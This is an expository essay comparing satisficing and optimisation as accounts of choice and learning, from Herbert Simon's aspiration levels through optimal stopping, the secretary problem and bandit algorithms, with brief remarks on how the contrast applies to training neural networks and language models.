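# Satisficing and optimisation as accounts of learning, in people and in AI systems

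## What satisficing and optimising mean

Satisficing and optimising are two accounts of how an agent, such as a person, animal, firm or machine, decides what to do. An agent that optimises looks for the option that scores best on a stated objective. An agent that satisfices searches until it finds an option that is good enough, then takes it and stops. Herbert Simon, who worked across economics, psychology and computer science, introduced the contrast, at first to criticise how economists modelled choice. Researchers have since applied it to learning, asking whether people gather evidence until they have the best possible rule or only until they have one that is good enough. A 2026 study by Guilbeault, Caplan and Yang on how people learn social conventions has reopened that question and extended it to artificial intelligence (AI), because engineers usually describe the training of AI systems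 as optimisation.

### The parts of each

Optimisation needs a set of options, an objective that gives every option a score, and a search for the option with the top score. Simon wrote these parts out in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a paper of 1955. It grew, according to McSweeney, in *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, from a study he had written two years earlier for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Let V(s) be the value of an outcome s to the agent, and P(s | a) the probability that s follows if the agent picks option a. The optimising agent picks the a that makes this sum, taken over all outcomes s, as large as possible:

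Σ P(s | a) × V(s)

An agent can also optimise other objectives. For example, an agent without probabilities can pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is still optimising, because the agent scores every option and picks the one with the highest score.

Simon objected to how much an optimising agent needs before it starts. It must put a value on every outcome, rank all outcomes consistently, and know which outcomes each option may lead to and how probable each one is, which leaves no room for outcomes it didn't foresee.

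His alternative has two elements, which Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, identify as an aspiration level and search. The aspiration level is the score at or above which an option counts as good enough, so that a whole scale of values shrinks to two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Search comes in because the agent does not begin with all its options laid out and has to look at them in turn. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, his Nobel lecture, described an agent that ends its search at the first option to reach the level. He took the idea of aspiration levels from psychologists, Kurt Lewin among them, who had found that people's aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. Artinger and colleagues condense his model into three steps:

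1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Look at options until one reaches the level, and take it.
3. If none does so within a fixed period, change the level by a set amount and return to step 2.

A woman looking for a flat gets a list of eight from a letting agent, all available until the end of the week. If she visited them all, she would score them, in order, 62, 74, 58, 66, 78, 71, 88 and 69 out of 100. As an optimiser, she visits all eight and takes the seventh. As a satisficer, she starts with an aspiration level of 80 and plans to reconsider it after three viewings. None of the first three reaches 80, so she lowers the level to 75. The fourth flat falls short, but the fifth scores 78, and she signs for it without seeing the rest. She has avoided three viewings and taken a flat ten points below the best, though she can't know the size of that gap. She still prefers better flats, and would have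 chosen the seventh if she had seen both. If she knew how the scores were distributed and how many points she would give up to avoid a viewing, she could use the mathematics of optimal stopping to calculate the best level to hold out for, but people looking for flats rarely know either.

To give each flat a single score out of 100, she must also decide how many minutes of commuting are worth a euro of rent, and how much more of either she would accept for a balcony. Simon's 1955 paper avoids this by setting a separate acceptable level for each attribute. She might require rent of at most 1,200 euros, a journey of at most forty minutes, and at least two rooms. Each flat then passes or fails on each count, and she never has to convert one into another. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) listed a common measure among the things that optimisation requires and satisficing does not.

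When nothing on the list passes, she can lower the level she will accept or widen the search to another district or another agent. Simon thought decision-makers differ in which they do more, and called those who widen the search more persistent.

The word "satisficing" first appeared in a second paper, published in 1956, about an organism with very modest powers of thought. In his autobiography, quoted by Collins (2012) in *Simon's Models of My Life*, Simon described the organism as having several needs that can't be measured on a common scale and surviving in an uncertain environment by simple rules of choice. He added that natural selection works the same way, since survivors need only be fitter than the competitors they displace.

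Later writers, and eventually Simon himself, also used "satisficing" more loosely, for any decision that does not optimise. This makes satisficing too easy to establish, because it includes people with no aspiration level, such as someone who picks a flat by tossing a coin or copying a friend. For satisficing to be a rival account of behaviour, rather than just a name for the failure of optimisation, there has to be evidence of an aspiration level and of a search that ends when an option meets it.

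### Procedure, appearance and outcome

Saying that someone optimises can mean that she lists the options, scores them and compares the scores. It can also mean that her choices look as if she had done this, whether or not she did, or that she ends up with the best option. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

In 1953, the economist Milton Friedman made famous the claim that people and firms behave as if they optimise. He gave the example of an expert billiard player who makes shots as if he could solve the equations for the paths of the balls. This hypothesis predicts the player's shots well, even though he does not solve the equations. Friedman argued that firms similarly behave as if they maximised their returns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* treats the phrase "as if" as a concession that the agent does not in fact maximise.

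Simon replied that researchers can watch people as they decide, so they need not infer everything from the results. He added that the results often fail to distinguish between the theories. For example, economists had long cited the fact that people buy less of something when its price rises as evidence that people maximise. But Gary Becker, who himself championed the maximising theory, had shown that the same pattern appears when buyers follow many kinds of irrational rules, because a higher price reduces what they can afford.

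Friedman's position is reasonable if the aim is to forecast a market, but it does not explain what the agent is doing, which is the purpose of a theory of learning. Still, the as-if method can predict a choice from the options and the objective alone. To predict a satisficer's choice, one must also know her aspiration level and the order in which she meets the options, which are often unknown. Simon granted in his dictionary entry *Satisficing* (reissued 2018) that his theory might describe real choices better yet predict less.

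Whether a procedure satisfices or optimises does not determine whether its outcome is the best available. If the letting agent had listed the flat worth 88 first, the satisficing tenant would have taken it after one viewing and got the best flat in town without looking for the best. Simon himself worked on the opposite case. He and three colleagues devised a rule for setting a factory's monthly output when demand fluctuates. A true optimum was impracticable to compute, so they assumed that costs followed a quadratic curve, which made the best rule easy to work out. Every step of the calculation was optimisation. They hoped that the resulting rule, which was optimal for the factory in the model, would be good enough for the real one.

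In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon was inclined to count even this as satisficing. That seems to stretch the word, since no aspiration level ended the calculation. The paper's main distinction holds up better. Simon calls behaviour substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational when it results from sensible deliberation. He thought economists had studied the first and psychologists the second, with little contact between them, though both called their subject rationality. The distinction also determines what evidence is relevant. A record of final choices can test claims about appearance and outcome, but testing a claim about procedure generally also requires knowing which options the agent looked at, in what order, and what had just happened when it stopped.

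### Risk, uncertainty and intractability

How far an agent can optimise depends on the problem. Artinger and colleagues sort problems using definitions from the statistician Leonard Savage. Under risk, the agent knows all its options, all the outcomes and the probability of each, as at a roulette table. If only the probabilities are missing, they call the situation ambiguous. Under uncertainty, nobody can list everything that might happen, as in Savage's own example of planning a picnic. A problem is intractable when it is completely specified but too big for a mind or a machine to identify the best answer. Chess, for example, has no hidden information or chance, but it allows some 10^120 different games, more than there are atoms in the universe.

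Simon used chess to show how much searching a player can avoid by looking for a good enough move. In the 1955 paper he took two positions from the middle of a game and looked sixteen moves ahead, eight for each side, which gives about 10^24 possible continuations. He needed to examine fewer than a hundred, because he looked only for a line that led to a clearly won position and dropped a move once it ran into trouble. Later research, which Simon summarised, found that strong players also rarely consider as many as a hundred branches before they move.

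Problems that are intractable at one time can become solvable later. Simon's other standard example was the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest route through a list of cities. Simon wrote in the 1970s that this problem could not be solved exactly for all but small lists, but mathematicians have since found exact solutions for tens of thousands of points. He expected such progress, and wrote in his Nobel lecture that advice on how to decide would change as computers and mathematical methods improved.

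More computing power helps less with uncertainty, and a case of uncertainty had set Simon thinking. In 1934 and 1935 he studied how the city of Milwaukee ran its playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department managed together. The two heads agreed on what the programme was for but quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. Simon's economics textbooks said to shift money from one to the other until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. The officials could not apply this rule because nobody had any measure of the good that a dollar did. They also pictured playgrounds differently, one as green space in a grey city and the other as a place where children play under an adult's guidance. Simon came to think that in most important decisions, as in this one, options still have to be found, their consequences are only partly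 known, and there is no agreed scale for comparing them.

Simon based his case in 1955 on what he called casual empiricism. He noted a complete lack of evidence that people perform the computations of the classical theory in complex situations, but this does not show that they satisfice. By 1978 he could cite field studies of decisions in firms. Even without those studies, his argument is strong against the claim that people actually carry out the optimising calculation, because nobody can do a calculation without its inputs. It is much weaker against the claim that people choose as if they were optimising, since Simon himself allowed that an agent whose aspirations adapt to experience might, in the long run, make the same choices as an optimiser who took search costs into account.

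The class of problem also affects which strategy does better. Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing usually does worse than optimising under risk, but can beat far more elaborate methods under uncertainty or intractability. Verdicts on satisficing are therefore hard to interpret unless they specify the class of problem.

### From choosing to learning

The flat-hunter makes one choice, whereas a learner faces a series of similar situations and carries something over from each to the next. Simon described research on learning as the study of how people draw information from one problem and store it so that later ones become easier. A learner therefore settles on a belief or a habit, such as the belief that flats near the river are damp, that a particular agent exaggerates, or that a certain greeting is the polite one locally. The learner then has to decide when to stop revising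 it, as the flat-hunter has to decide when to stop searching.

Suppose the same woman moves every year. If she learns as a satisficer, she keeps to her usual agent and district as long as they yield flats that reach her level, and reconsiders when they don't. If she learns as an optimiser, she keeps adjusting her habits as long as she expects an improvement worth the trouble. The two may behave identically for years. They differ when a habit is working tolerably and a better one is available, because the satisficer then has no reason to look for it.

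Stopping early does more harm in learning than in a single choice. Often the only way to find out about an option is to try it, and Simon remarked in 1955 that an organism does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese. Each choice brings information as well as a reward, so a learner who settles early may never collect the evidence that would have changed her mind. But when evidence is scarce, a learner who keeps revising her view may be reacting to chance, since three damp flats by the river could just be bad luck.

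Learning also enters Simon's model through the aspiration level, which changes with experience. Someone who has seen several excellent flats sets a higher standard next time. A satisficing learner may therefore be learning both what is available and how good an option must be to accept it. If she suddenly abandons an old habit, an observer cannot tell straight away whether her knowledge of the options or her standard has changed.

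### Where the contrast could apply to AI

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon treated AI as a satisficing method and contrasted it with operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. Operations researchers simplified a problem until they could compute the exact optimum, while AI programs kept more of the real problem and used rules of thumb to search for an acceptable answer. Simon had in mind programs whose rules people wrote by hand, and most of today's AI systems work differently.

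The AI systems discussed here are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that use many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output. Developers do not set the parameters by hand. They choose a loss function, which measures the network's error on a body of training data, and a program adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Fitting a straight line to a set of points is the simplest case; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as choosing weights that minimise the squared distance between predictions and data. A formula gives the best line directly, but there is no such formula for a neural network, so developers use gradient descent, in which a computer works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, moves all the parameters slightly that way, and repeats the step many times.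 In reinforcement learning, the system has no correct answers to imitate. It tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. Developers then usually train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, to answer questions and carry out tasks.

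Satisficing and optimising could describe an AI system's training, its behaviour once trained, or the goal its designers give it. In training, gradient descent might continue towards the lowest possible loss or settle at parameters that are good enough. Once trained, the model might weigh all its options or take the first acceptable one. The answer for training does not settle the answer for behaviour, because a language model that lowered its loss by imitating the writing of people who satisfice might well satisfice too. Designers choose the goal, and can ask for as much of something as possible, for a stated amount and no more, or for a combination of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, whose makers maximise its accuracy but only set acceptable levels for its false alarms and running time.

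## Mathematical results on whether satisficing is a kind of optimisation

Some well-known mathematics suggests that satisficing is a special case of optimising, in which case contrasting the two would lose most of its point. In many search problems, an agent who wants the best result after subtracting the resources she spends searching should do what a satisficer does and take the first option that reaches a certain level. A more general argument turns any satisficer into a maximiser by redefining what she maximises. Both arguments are mathematically valid, but there is dispute over whether they apply to an agent who has to find her level without the information that the calculations use.

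### When a threshold is the best policy

Optimal stopping is the branch of mathematics that deals with when to end a search. Suppose that options arrive one at a time, that each look costs c, and that the searcher knows the distribution F of the options' values, though not the value of the next one. She may go back to anything she has already seen. If her best option so far is worth r, another look helps only if it turns up something better, and then only by the difference. Where f is the density of F, the expected gain from one more look is this integral, taken over all values x above r:

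∫ (x − r) f(x) dx

The gain shrinks as r rises, because there is less room to improve on it. The gain equals c at a value of r that economists call the reservation value. She should look again if r is below that value and stop if it is above.

This compares stopping with taking exactly one more look, but she might consider several. In *Bounded Rationality Lecture 1*, slides for a Princeton course, Dean works backwards from the last option to show that this comparison is enough. If her best option is below the reservation value, one more look is already worthwhile, so she should continue. If it is above, it will still be above after another look, because she keeps the best option she has found. She would stop after that look, so she is choosing only between no more looks and one, and one is not worthwhile.

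Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each look subtracts 0.02 from the final value. The expected gain is then (1 − r)²/2, which equals 0.02 when r is 0.8. One option in five reaches 0.8, so she takes five looks on average, which subtract 0.1. The option she accepts is between 0.8 and 1, and averages 0.9, so her average net value is 0.8. A searcher who held out for 0.9 would need ten looks on average and net 0.75, and one who took the first option would net 0.48. Deciding in advance to see a fixed number of options and keep the best also does worse, netting about 0.74 with the best number, which is six.

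So the optimiser sets a level, looks at options in turn and takes the first that reaches it. The calculation also implies that her level should depend on the cost of a look and the spread of the values, but not on the number of options on the list. If a look cost 0.08, her level should be 0.6. If instead the values lay between 0.25 and 0.75, with the same average as before but less spread, it should be about 0.61.

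Simon himself worked out a case of this kind in an appendix to *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, about a man selling his house. Each day the man sets an acceptance price. He takes the highest offer above it, and if there is none he keeps the house and sets a new price the next day. Simon proved that the best price for any day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day and setting his prices optimally afterwards. If there is a final day on which he will accept any offer, he can work backwards from it. Suppose he gets one offer a day for three days, equally likely to be anywhere from 200,000 to 300,000 euros. On the third day he can expect 250,000, so on the second he should refuse anything less. Being able to refuse raises what he can expect from the second day to 262,500, which is therefore his acceptance price on the first.

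His price falls from day to day, much as the flat-hunter's level fell after three disappointing viewings. But he planned every reduction before the first offer arrived. An observer who saw only the falling levels could not tell which of the two had done the calculation.

The secretary problem removes the assumption that the searcher knows how values are distributed. An employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order, must accept or reject each one immediately, and knows only how those she has met rank against each other. She counts hiring anyone but the best as a failure. The solution, which Artinger and colleagues cite from a 1966 paper by Gilbert and Mosteller, is to reject the first 37 per cent (more exactly 1/e, where e is about 2.718) and then take the first applicant who is better than all of those. With eight applicants she should reject the first three, which gives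 her a 41 per cent chance of hiring the best.

The flat-hunter could use this rule if each of her eight flats went to somebody else as soon as she left it. Her first three scored 62, 74 and 58, so she would take the next flat that scored above 74. That is the fifth, at 78, which she also took as a satisficer. She would miss the best flat, as happens more often than not with this rule, even though it gives her the best possible chance of getting it. The rule is also optimal only if her sole aim is to get the best flat. A shorter search would get her a higher score on average, according to work by Todd and Miller that Artinger and colleagues report.

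### Rewriting satisficing as maximisation

The more general argument does not depend on search costs. For a satisficer with aspiration level A, we can define an indicator function g, which equals 1 for every option at or above A and 0 for every other. The highest possible value of g is 1, so any option the satisficer accepts maximises g, which makes her an optimiser. The argument extends to options with uncertain results. The expected value of g is then the probability of reaching A, so maximising it means picking the option most likely to be good enough. Artinger and colleagues mention an early model of this type, by Borch in 1968, in which a decision-maker tries to minimise the probability of bankruptcy.

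Simon himself raised the objection that people usually care about differences above the acceptable level. In his example, a seller regards 15,000 dollars as acceptable for his house, so offers of 16,000 and 25,000 are both satisfactory, but he would prefer 25,000. One of Simon's answers was that the seller may never have both offers at the same time, in which case the function only has to determine when he stops looking. Another was that the function may roughly approximate a scale of value that rises steeply and then flattens out.

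On the first answer, g describes when a person stops searching, not what she wants. A true maximiser of g who could have either a flat worth 78 or one worth 88 would not care which she got, whereas the flat-hunter would choose the second. Diecidue and van de Ven's 2008 model, which Artinger and colleagues describe, avoids this problem by keeping an ordinary scale of value and adding a bonus for the chance of reaching the aspiration level and a penalty for the chance of missing it. The agent in this model therefore still cares about the ten-point difference. But she scores every option and picks the highest total, so she has an aspiration level but doesn't do the kind of search that makes one useful.

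The rewriting also works the other way, because an optimiser is a satisficer whose aspiration level equals the highest available score. Simon made a similar point about linear programming, a method for planning production under limits on labour and materials. Instead of maximising the pay-off, a planner can require it to exceed some amount and treat that requirement as one more limit. If rewriting were enough to show that satisficing is really optimisation, it would also show the reverse.

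The rewriting leaves out the difference in work between satisficing and optimising, which is largely what a theory of procedure is about. The woman can confirm that a flat scores at least 75 by seeing that flat alone, but to confirm that it is the best of eight she has to see all eight, unless she has some other way of ruling out the rest.

The same trick works for someone who chooses flats by tossing a coin, since one can always define a function that equals 1 for whatever the coin selects. An account that fits every possible behaviour gives no reason to expect one rather than another. Dean explains that satisficing has the same weakness when final choices are the only data. If a satisficer always meets the options in the same order, her choices pass the consistency test economists use to recognise a maximiser, which is that someone who has chosen A when B was available never chooses B when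 A is available. If the order varies and nobody records it, any set of choices is compatible with satisficing, because whatever she picked could have been the first acceptable option she saw.

Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, avoid this problem by assuming that a researcher can see which option a person favours at each moment while she is still deciding. They prove exactly which records of this kind could come from someone who searches in sequence and stops when an option reaches a fixed level. If the flat-hunter favours a flat worth 70 and then switches to a better one, her level must be above 70. If another of her searches ends at 65 while a flat worth 80 is still on the list, no fixed level can explain both searches, so data of this kind can show that satisficing is false.

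The optimal-stopping account needs a similar constraint, because an observer who is free to assume a cost can make any level look optimal. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, any level r is optimal if each look costs (1 − r)²/2. To test the account, a researcher has to measure the cost separately, or change it and check whether the level moves as calculated. Someone who still holds out for 0.8 after the cost of a look rises from 0.02 to 0.08 is not solving the stopping problem, though they may well be satisficing.

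### The cost of finding the right level

Calculating a reservation value takes much more knowledge than using one. Simon made this point about the house seller in his example, who would need almost complete information about the offers he would get on every later day. Simon thought that a seller without this information would start with a high price and adjust it in response to the offers he received, without calculating any probabilities.

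Errors about the distribution can substantially reduce the searcher's payoff. If the searcher who loses 0.02 with each look believes that values run up to 1, when they actually stop at 0.85, she holds out for 0.8, needs seventeen looks on average and nets about 0.49. Had she known the true range, she would have accepted anything above about 0.67 and netted about 0.67 on average. If values stopped just short of 0.8 and she never revised her belief, she would search forever. Her rule is still optimal for the distribution she assumes. The secretary rule is safer in this respect because it sets its level from the applicants themselves, but the employer must know how many there are and that they come in random order.

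An optimiser can try to learn the distribution during the search, starting from a guess about which distributions are likely and revising it with each offer. This is often sensible, but it makes the calculation harder and requires her to list the possible distributions in advance, which she cannot do under uncertainty. Even if she learned the distribution, she would still be missing two things that Simon thought agents generally lack: knowledge of what she would give up by searching further, and a common scale for different kinds of pay-off.

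Even when the information is available, working out the answer takes effort. Economists have often replied to Simon by counting that effort as a cost, so that a person who settles for less than the best is optimising under constraints. In a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Leonard Savage considered someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Standard theory requires her to compute the digit, even if the computation would cost more than she could win. Savage suspected that the theory could not allow for the cost of thinking without running into paradox, but he was unable to prove it.

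Including the effort of deciding in an optimisation problem leads to a regress. Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, writes P for a decision problem and F(P) for the same problem with the effort of solving P included. An agent solving F(P) chooses how much effort to spend on approximating the best decision in P, and she should stop when the improvement she expects from a further unit of effort is worth no more than that effort. But F(P) also takes effort to solve, often more than P did. Including that effort gives F(F(P)), and there is no obvious place to stop. Conlisk quotes the economist Sidney Winter, who suspected in 1975 that an optimisation that accounts for its own effort runs into the logical difficulties of self-reference, and Leif Johansen, who concluded two years later: "At some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds."

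Conlisk's practical advice is to stop at F(P). He concedes that this may be only a convenient compromise, because someone who cannot solve P has no obvious way to solve F(P). One possible defence is that people learn the right amount of thought through practice. He argues that this requires a long series of problems that stay hard and all call for the same amount of thought, and that people must actually converge on that amount.

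Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, set out to show that the regress is harmless. He imagines an agent who can take either 100 dollars or a bet that pays 200 dollars if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. She has all the information she needs to work out the better choice, but she doesn't know what it implies. A model of her choice must therefore also include the option of testing the number on a computer. She may be unsure whether her computer can do the job, so the model must include further options, such as buying a book of algorithms, and she may be unsure about those too. Lipman proved that this expansion reaches a fixed point, meaning a set of options that already contains every way of resolving the agent's doubts about the options in it, although the sequence may have to continue beyond every finite step. At the fixed point, the agent picks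 the option that seems best to her.

The theorem shows that one can consistently describe an agent of limited ability as choosing optimally. She need not work through the infinite regress herself, because the person building the model does that. But Lipman's proof gives no method for constructing the fixed point, and he takes the agent's perception of her options as given, however mistaken it may be. "Optimal" then means only that she does what seems best to her at the time. The flat-hunter who signs for the fifth flat because it seems time to stop is optimal in this sense, but she would also have been optimal if she had stopped at the first or gone on to the eighth, if that had seemed best to her. Lipman avoids the regress by making the claim compatible with almost any search, and the agent's perceptions play the same role as Johansen's intuitive grounds.

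### Heuristics as the best use of a limited mind

A more informative way of bringing in the cost of thought is to let something other than the agent do the optimising. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose this as a method for psychology. A heuristic is a simple rule for reaching a decision from limited information. The researcher specifies which heuristics a human brain could carry out and what each would cost in time and mental effort, then finds the heuristic h that makes this difference as large as possible:

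E[value of the result of h] − E[cost of running h]

Here E is the expected value. Suppose the searcher who loses 0.02 per look could follow only two rules: take the first option, or look at six and keep the best. The second nets about 0.74 on average, against 0.48 for the first. But if the mental effort of keeping track of six options reduced her net by a further 0.3, taking the first would be the resource-rational rule.

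Lieder and Griffiths think that people don't have to solve this problem themselves, because evolution, childhood development and lifelong learning have mostly solved it already. A person can follow a simple rule without working out why it is good, and so avoids the regress. They also regard satisficing as a rule that a well-adapted mind would use when information takes time or effort to get, citing *Search and Satisficing* by Caplin, Dean and Martin. On this view, Simon was right that people satisfice, and optimisation explains why they use that procedure rather than another.

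Unlike the indicator-function argument, the method makes predictions that can turn out to be false. In one much-studied task, people judge whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right, and earn points for correct answers. In 2006, Bogacz and colleagues calculated how much evidence people should gather before answering if they want to earn the most points per second. According to Lieder and Griffiths, later work found that people gather more than that. A researcher could rescue the theory by supposing that people have some further cost or aim, but with enough freedom to add these, any behaviour would count as optimal. The method is therefore informative only when researchers fix the costs before they look at the behaviour, or at least test a revised model on fresh data.

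Gigerenzer and others who study ecological rationality, meaning how well a strategy suits its environment, have a different objection. Artinger and colleagues, who take this view, hold that under uncertainty or intractability nobody, including the researcher, can determine the optimal action. They would first observe which rules people use, then test whether those rules predict new cases better than rivals, including elaborate optimising models. A rule that predicts better than the rivals tested may still not be the best possible.

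Lieder and Griffiths partly anticipate this. They acknowledge that their basic formula assumes known outcomes and probabilities, and offer a second version in which the best heuristic is the one that is best given the information experience and evolution have provided. But the researcher must still use that information to assign probabilities to different environments, and under uncertainty there is no complete list of environments. The resource-rational method is therefore strongest in laboratory tasks, where the researcher has set the probabilities. For a problem such as choosing a career, it seems more honest to test competing rules against each other.

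Their account also leaves open whether learning, if it helps select good heuristics, continues until it finds the best one or settles for one that works. Lieder and Griffiths do not expect perfection, because the mechanisms of adaptation have limits too, and they suggest that a person may need heuristics for choosing heuristics. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, finds their approach convincing as a research method but not as a standard for judging how rational people are.

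### Thresholds and learners

Most results showing that a fixed threshold is optimal assume a searcher who knows the distribution of offers before she starts. A learner doesn't know it, so each offer also gives her evidence about what else is available. The optimal rule may then no longer be a satisficing one.

Suppose that a learner pays 0.02 to see each offer and knows only that offers are spread evenly either from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 0.5, which she at first thinks equally likely. After three offers below 0.3, she gets one worth 0.45. Four offers below 0.5 are sixteen times as probable if the range ends at 0.5, so 0.45 is probably close to the best she will find, and her optimal policy is to take it. If the fourth offer had been worth 0.6, she would have known that the range extends to 1 and should have held out for at least 0.8. The optimal learner thus accepts 0.45 but would have rejected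 0.6, which a satisficer who reached the fourth offer with a set aspiration level could not do.

A proof can show what the best policy would be for a learner with stated knowledge, costs and aims, and that policy is sometimes a threshold, but a proof cannot show whether a real learner who uses a threshold arrived at it by optimising. This matters for the claim by Guilbeault, Caplan and Yang that people learn conventions by a threshold instead of optimising. Their threshold comes from Yang's tolerance principle, on which a learner adopts a rule over N items only if it has at most N divided by the natural logarithm of N exceptions. Yang derived that limit by asking when having the rule saves processing time, so finding that people switch at a threshold does not rule out optimisation. The evidence has to come from cases where the two accounts predict that people switch at different points, or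 from how the threshold moves when costs, rewards or the range of options change.

Mathematicians can also prove results about where a process of adjustment leads. A learner who knows nothing about distributions may simply raise her aspiration level when things go well and lower it when they go badly. Whether she ends up making the same choices as an optimiser depends on how she adjusts that level and how her environment, including any other learners in it, responds.

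## Mathematical models of learners with aspiration levels

A learner who adjusts her aspiration level by experience ends up making the same choices as an optimiser under some conditions and stays with a worse option permanently under others. But in some games, two such learners both do better than two optimisers would.

### Two learners in the same problem

In a typical model, a satisficing learner repeats three steps:

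1. Take an action and note the payoff.
2. If the payoff reaches the aspiration level, take the same action next time. If it doesn't, switch to another action, or become more likely to.
3. Move the aspiration level some way towards recent payoffs.

The third step is often a weighted average. If H is the old aspiration level and x is the learner's recent payoff, the new level is αH + (1 − α)x, where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.9, a learner who aspires to 80 and gets 60 lowers her level to 78.

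Researchers usually study the optimising learner in a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". She chooses repeatedly among options whose average payoffs she can learn only by trying them. If she always chose the option with the highest estimated payoff, she might never retry a good one that began with a run of bad luck. The algorithm UCB1 therefore adds a bonus to each option's average payoff so far and picks the option with the highest total. An option's bonus shrinks when she tries it and grows slowly while she doesn't. Another algorithm, Thompson sampling, picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far.

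The usual score for such algorithms is regret, the total payoff lost by comparison with always choosing the best option. If μ* is the best option's average payoff and μ(t) is the average payoff of the option chosen in round t, then regret over T rounds is:

T × μ* − Σ μ(t)

Suppose a commuter can take either of two buses. The first gets her to work on time on 60 per cent of days and the second on 70 per cent, but she doesn't know this at first. If she satisfices with an aspiration level of 50 per cent and settles on the first bus, she will be on time on about 600 of 1,000 mornings. She would have managed about 700 on the second bus, so her regret is 100, even though she meets her own standard. If she aspires to 80 per cent, neither bus is good enough and she never settles. If she then splits her mornings evenly between the two, she will be on time about 650 times, which reduces her regret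 to 50 but leaves her 150 short of her own standard. With an aspiration level of 65 per cent, she would settle on the second bus.

This assumes that she judges a bus by its average. On any one morning it is either on time or late, so a learner who compared single results with 50 per cent would switch after every late arrival. Even a learner who uses the running average will probably explore more than she intends to. There is a two-in-three chance that bad luck will take the first bus's average below 50 per cent at some point, usually within the first few mornings, and she will then switch.

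An optimiser also takes the worse bus sometimes. In 1985, Lai and Robbins proved a lower limit on how often it must do so, and *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) starts from that result. A learner who does well whatever the true figures are must try each worse option at least about ln(T)/D times in T rounds, where D measures how easily results distinguish that option from the best one. For the two buses, D is about 0.023, so the limit is roughly 310 mornings on the worse bus out of 1,000, which means about 31 extra late arrivals. The formula is exact only in the long run. Over a million mornings, it gives only about 61 extra late arrivals, whereas the commuter who settled on the first bus would have 100,000.

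### How a satisficer can reach the optimum

The commuter who settled on the first bus had a fixed aspiration level. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, showed that a satisficer whose level moves in the right way will end up choosing the best option almost all the time. Their learner gives each option a score, which is this sum over all the times she has tried it, where x is the payoff she got and H is her current aspiration level:

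Σ (x − H)

The learner always picks the option with the highest score, and untried options score zero. If an option beats her aspiration level, its score keeps rising and she stays with it, but if it falls short, its score drops below zero and she switches to another. After each round, she moves her aspiration level towards the best average payoff that any option has given her.

A learner chooses repeatedly between two options, one that always pays 60 and one that always pays 70. If her aspiration level starts at 100, the options fall short by 40 and 30. She switches between them, choosing each in inverse proportion to its shortfall, so she chooses the first three times for every four times she chooses the second. Meanwhile, her level drops towards 70. At 71 the shortfalls are 11 and 1, which pushes the ratio towards one to eleven, and in the limit she chooses the second option almost every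 time. But if her level starts at 50 and she happens to begin with the first option, her level rises towards 60 and she never tries the second.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's first theorem extends this to payoffs that vary by chance. It assumes a finite number of options, each with a fixed payoff distribution of finite variance. For any probability below 1, a high enough starting aspiration level ensures, with at least that probability, that the share of choices going to the best option tends to 1. The level needed depends on the payoffs, so no single starting level is high enough for every problem.

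The second theorem removes this dependence. From time to time, the learner resets her aspiration level to a fixed amount above the best average so far. If she keeps doing this forever, but less and less often, the share of choices going to the best option tends to 1 with probability 1, whatever the payoffs and wherever she started. Gilboa and Schmeidler conclude that it is roughly "more important not to lose hope than to have great expectations". She also has to let her aspiration level come back down, since otherwise every option looks almost equally bad and she spreads her choices nearly evenly.

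This learner has an aspiration level but never permanently stops searching. Her resets serve the same purpose as an optimiser's exploration, and Gilboa and Schmeidler compare them to the random noise that engineers add to a search to stop it getting stuck. Unlike an optimiser who starts with beliefs about the possible payoff distributions, she has no such beliefs to be wrong about. But the theorems describe only the limit, and a learner who questions her habits ever more rarely may take a very long time to get there.

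*Case-based learning with different similarity functions* proves that the result also does not generally hold when options resemble one another, as when a seller who has tried a price of 20 dollars has some idea of what 20.01 would bring. Gilboa and Schmeidler had expected a similar theorem to hold for such cases. With one class of similarity function, the learner ends up choosing only options at the extremes of the range, and restoring the result requires changing both the similarity function and the rule for adjusting aspirations.

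### Regret measured against a target

Other researchers keep the aspiration level fixed and measure losses against it. If S is the target, satisficing regret is this sum over all rounds:

Σ max(S − μ(t), 0)

Rounds spent on options above the target add nothing, and they can't make up for rounds spent below it. Reverdy and colleagues add a second threshold, which sets how confident the learner must be that an option reaches the target. A learner who requires certainty never stops exploring, while one who accepts 95 per cent confidence can settle after a finite number of tries.

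Reverdy and colleagues also claimed that satisficing regret must grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds for the learner who insists on certainty, as ordinary regret does for an optimiser. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023) corrected this in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, because the earlier proof used a limit for learners who have to find every option above the target, and a satisficer needs only one. In the simple rule they studied, the learner tries each option once. In every later round, she takes the option with the highest average so far if that average reaches the target, and otherwise picks at random. They proved that her expected satisficing regret stays below a fixed bound however long she continues, as long as some option's true average exceeds the target. UCB1 has no such bound, because it keeps returning to options below the target.

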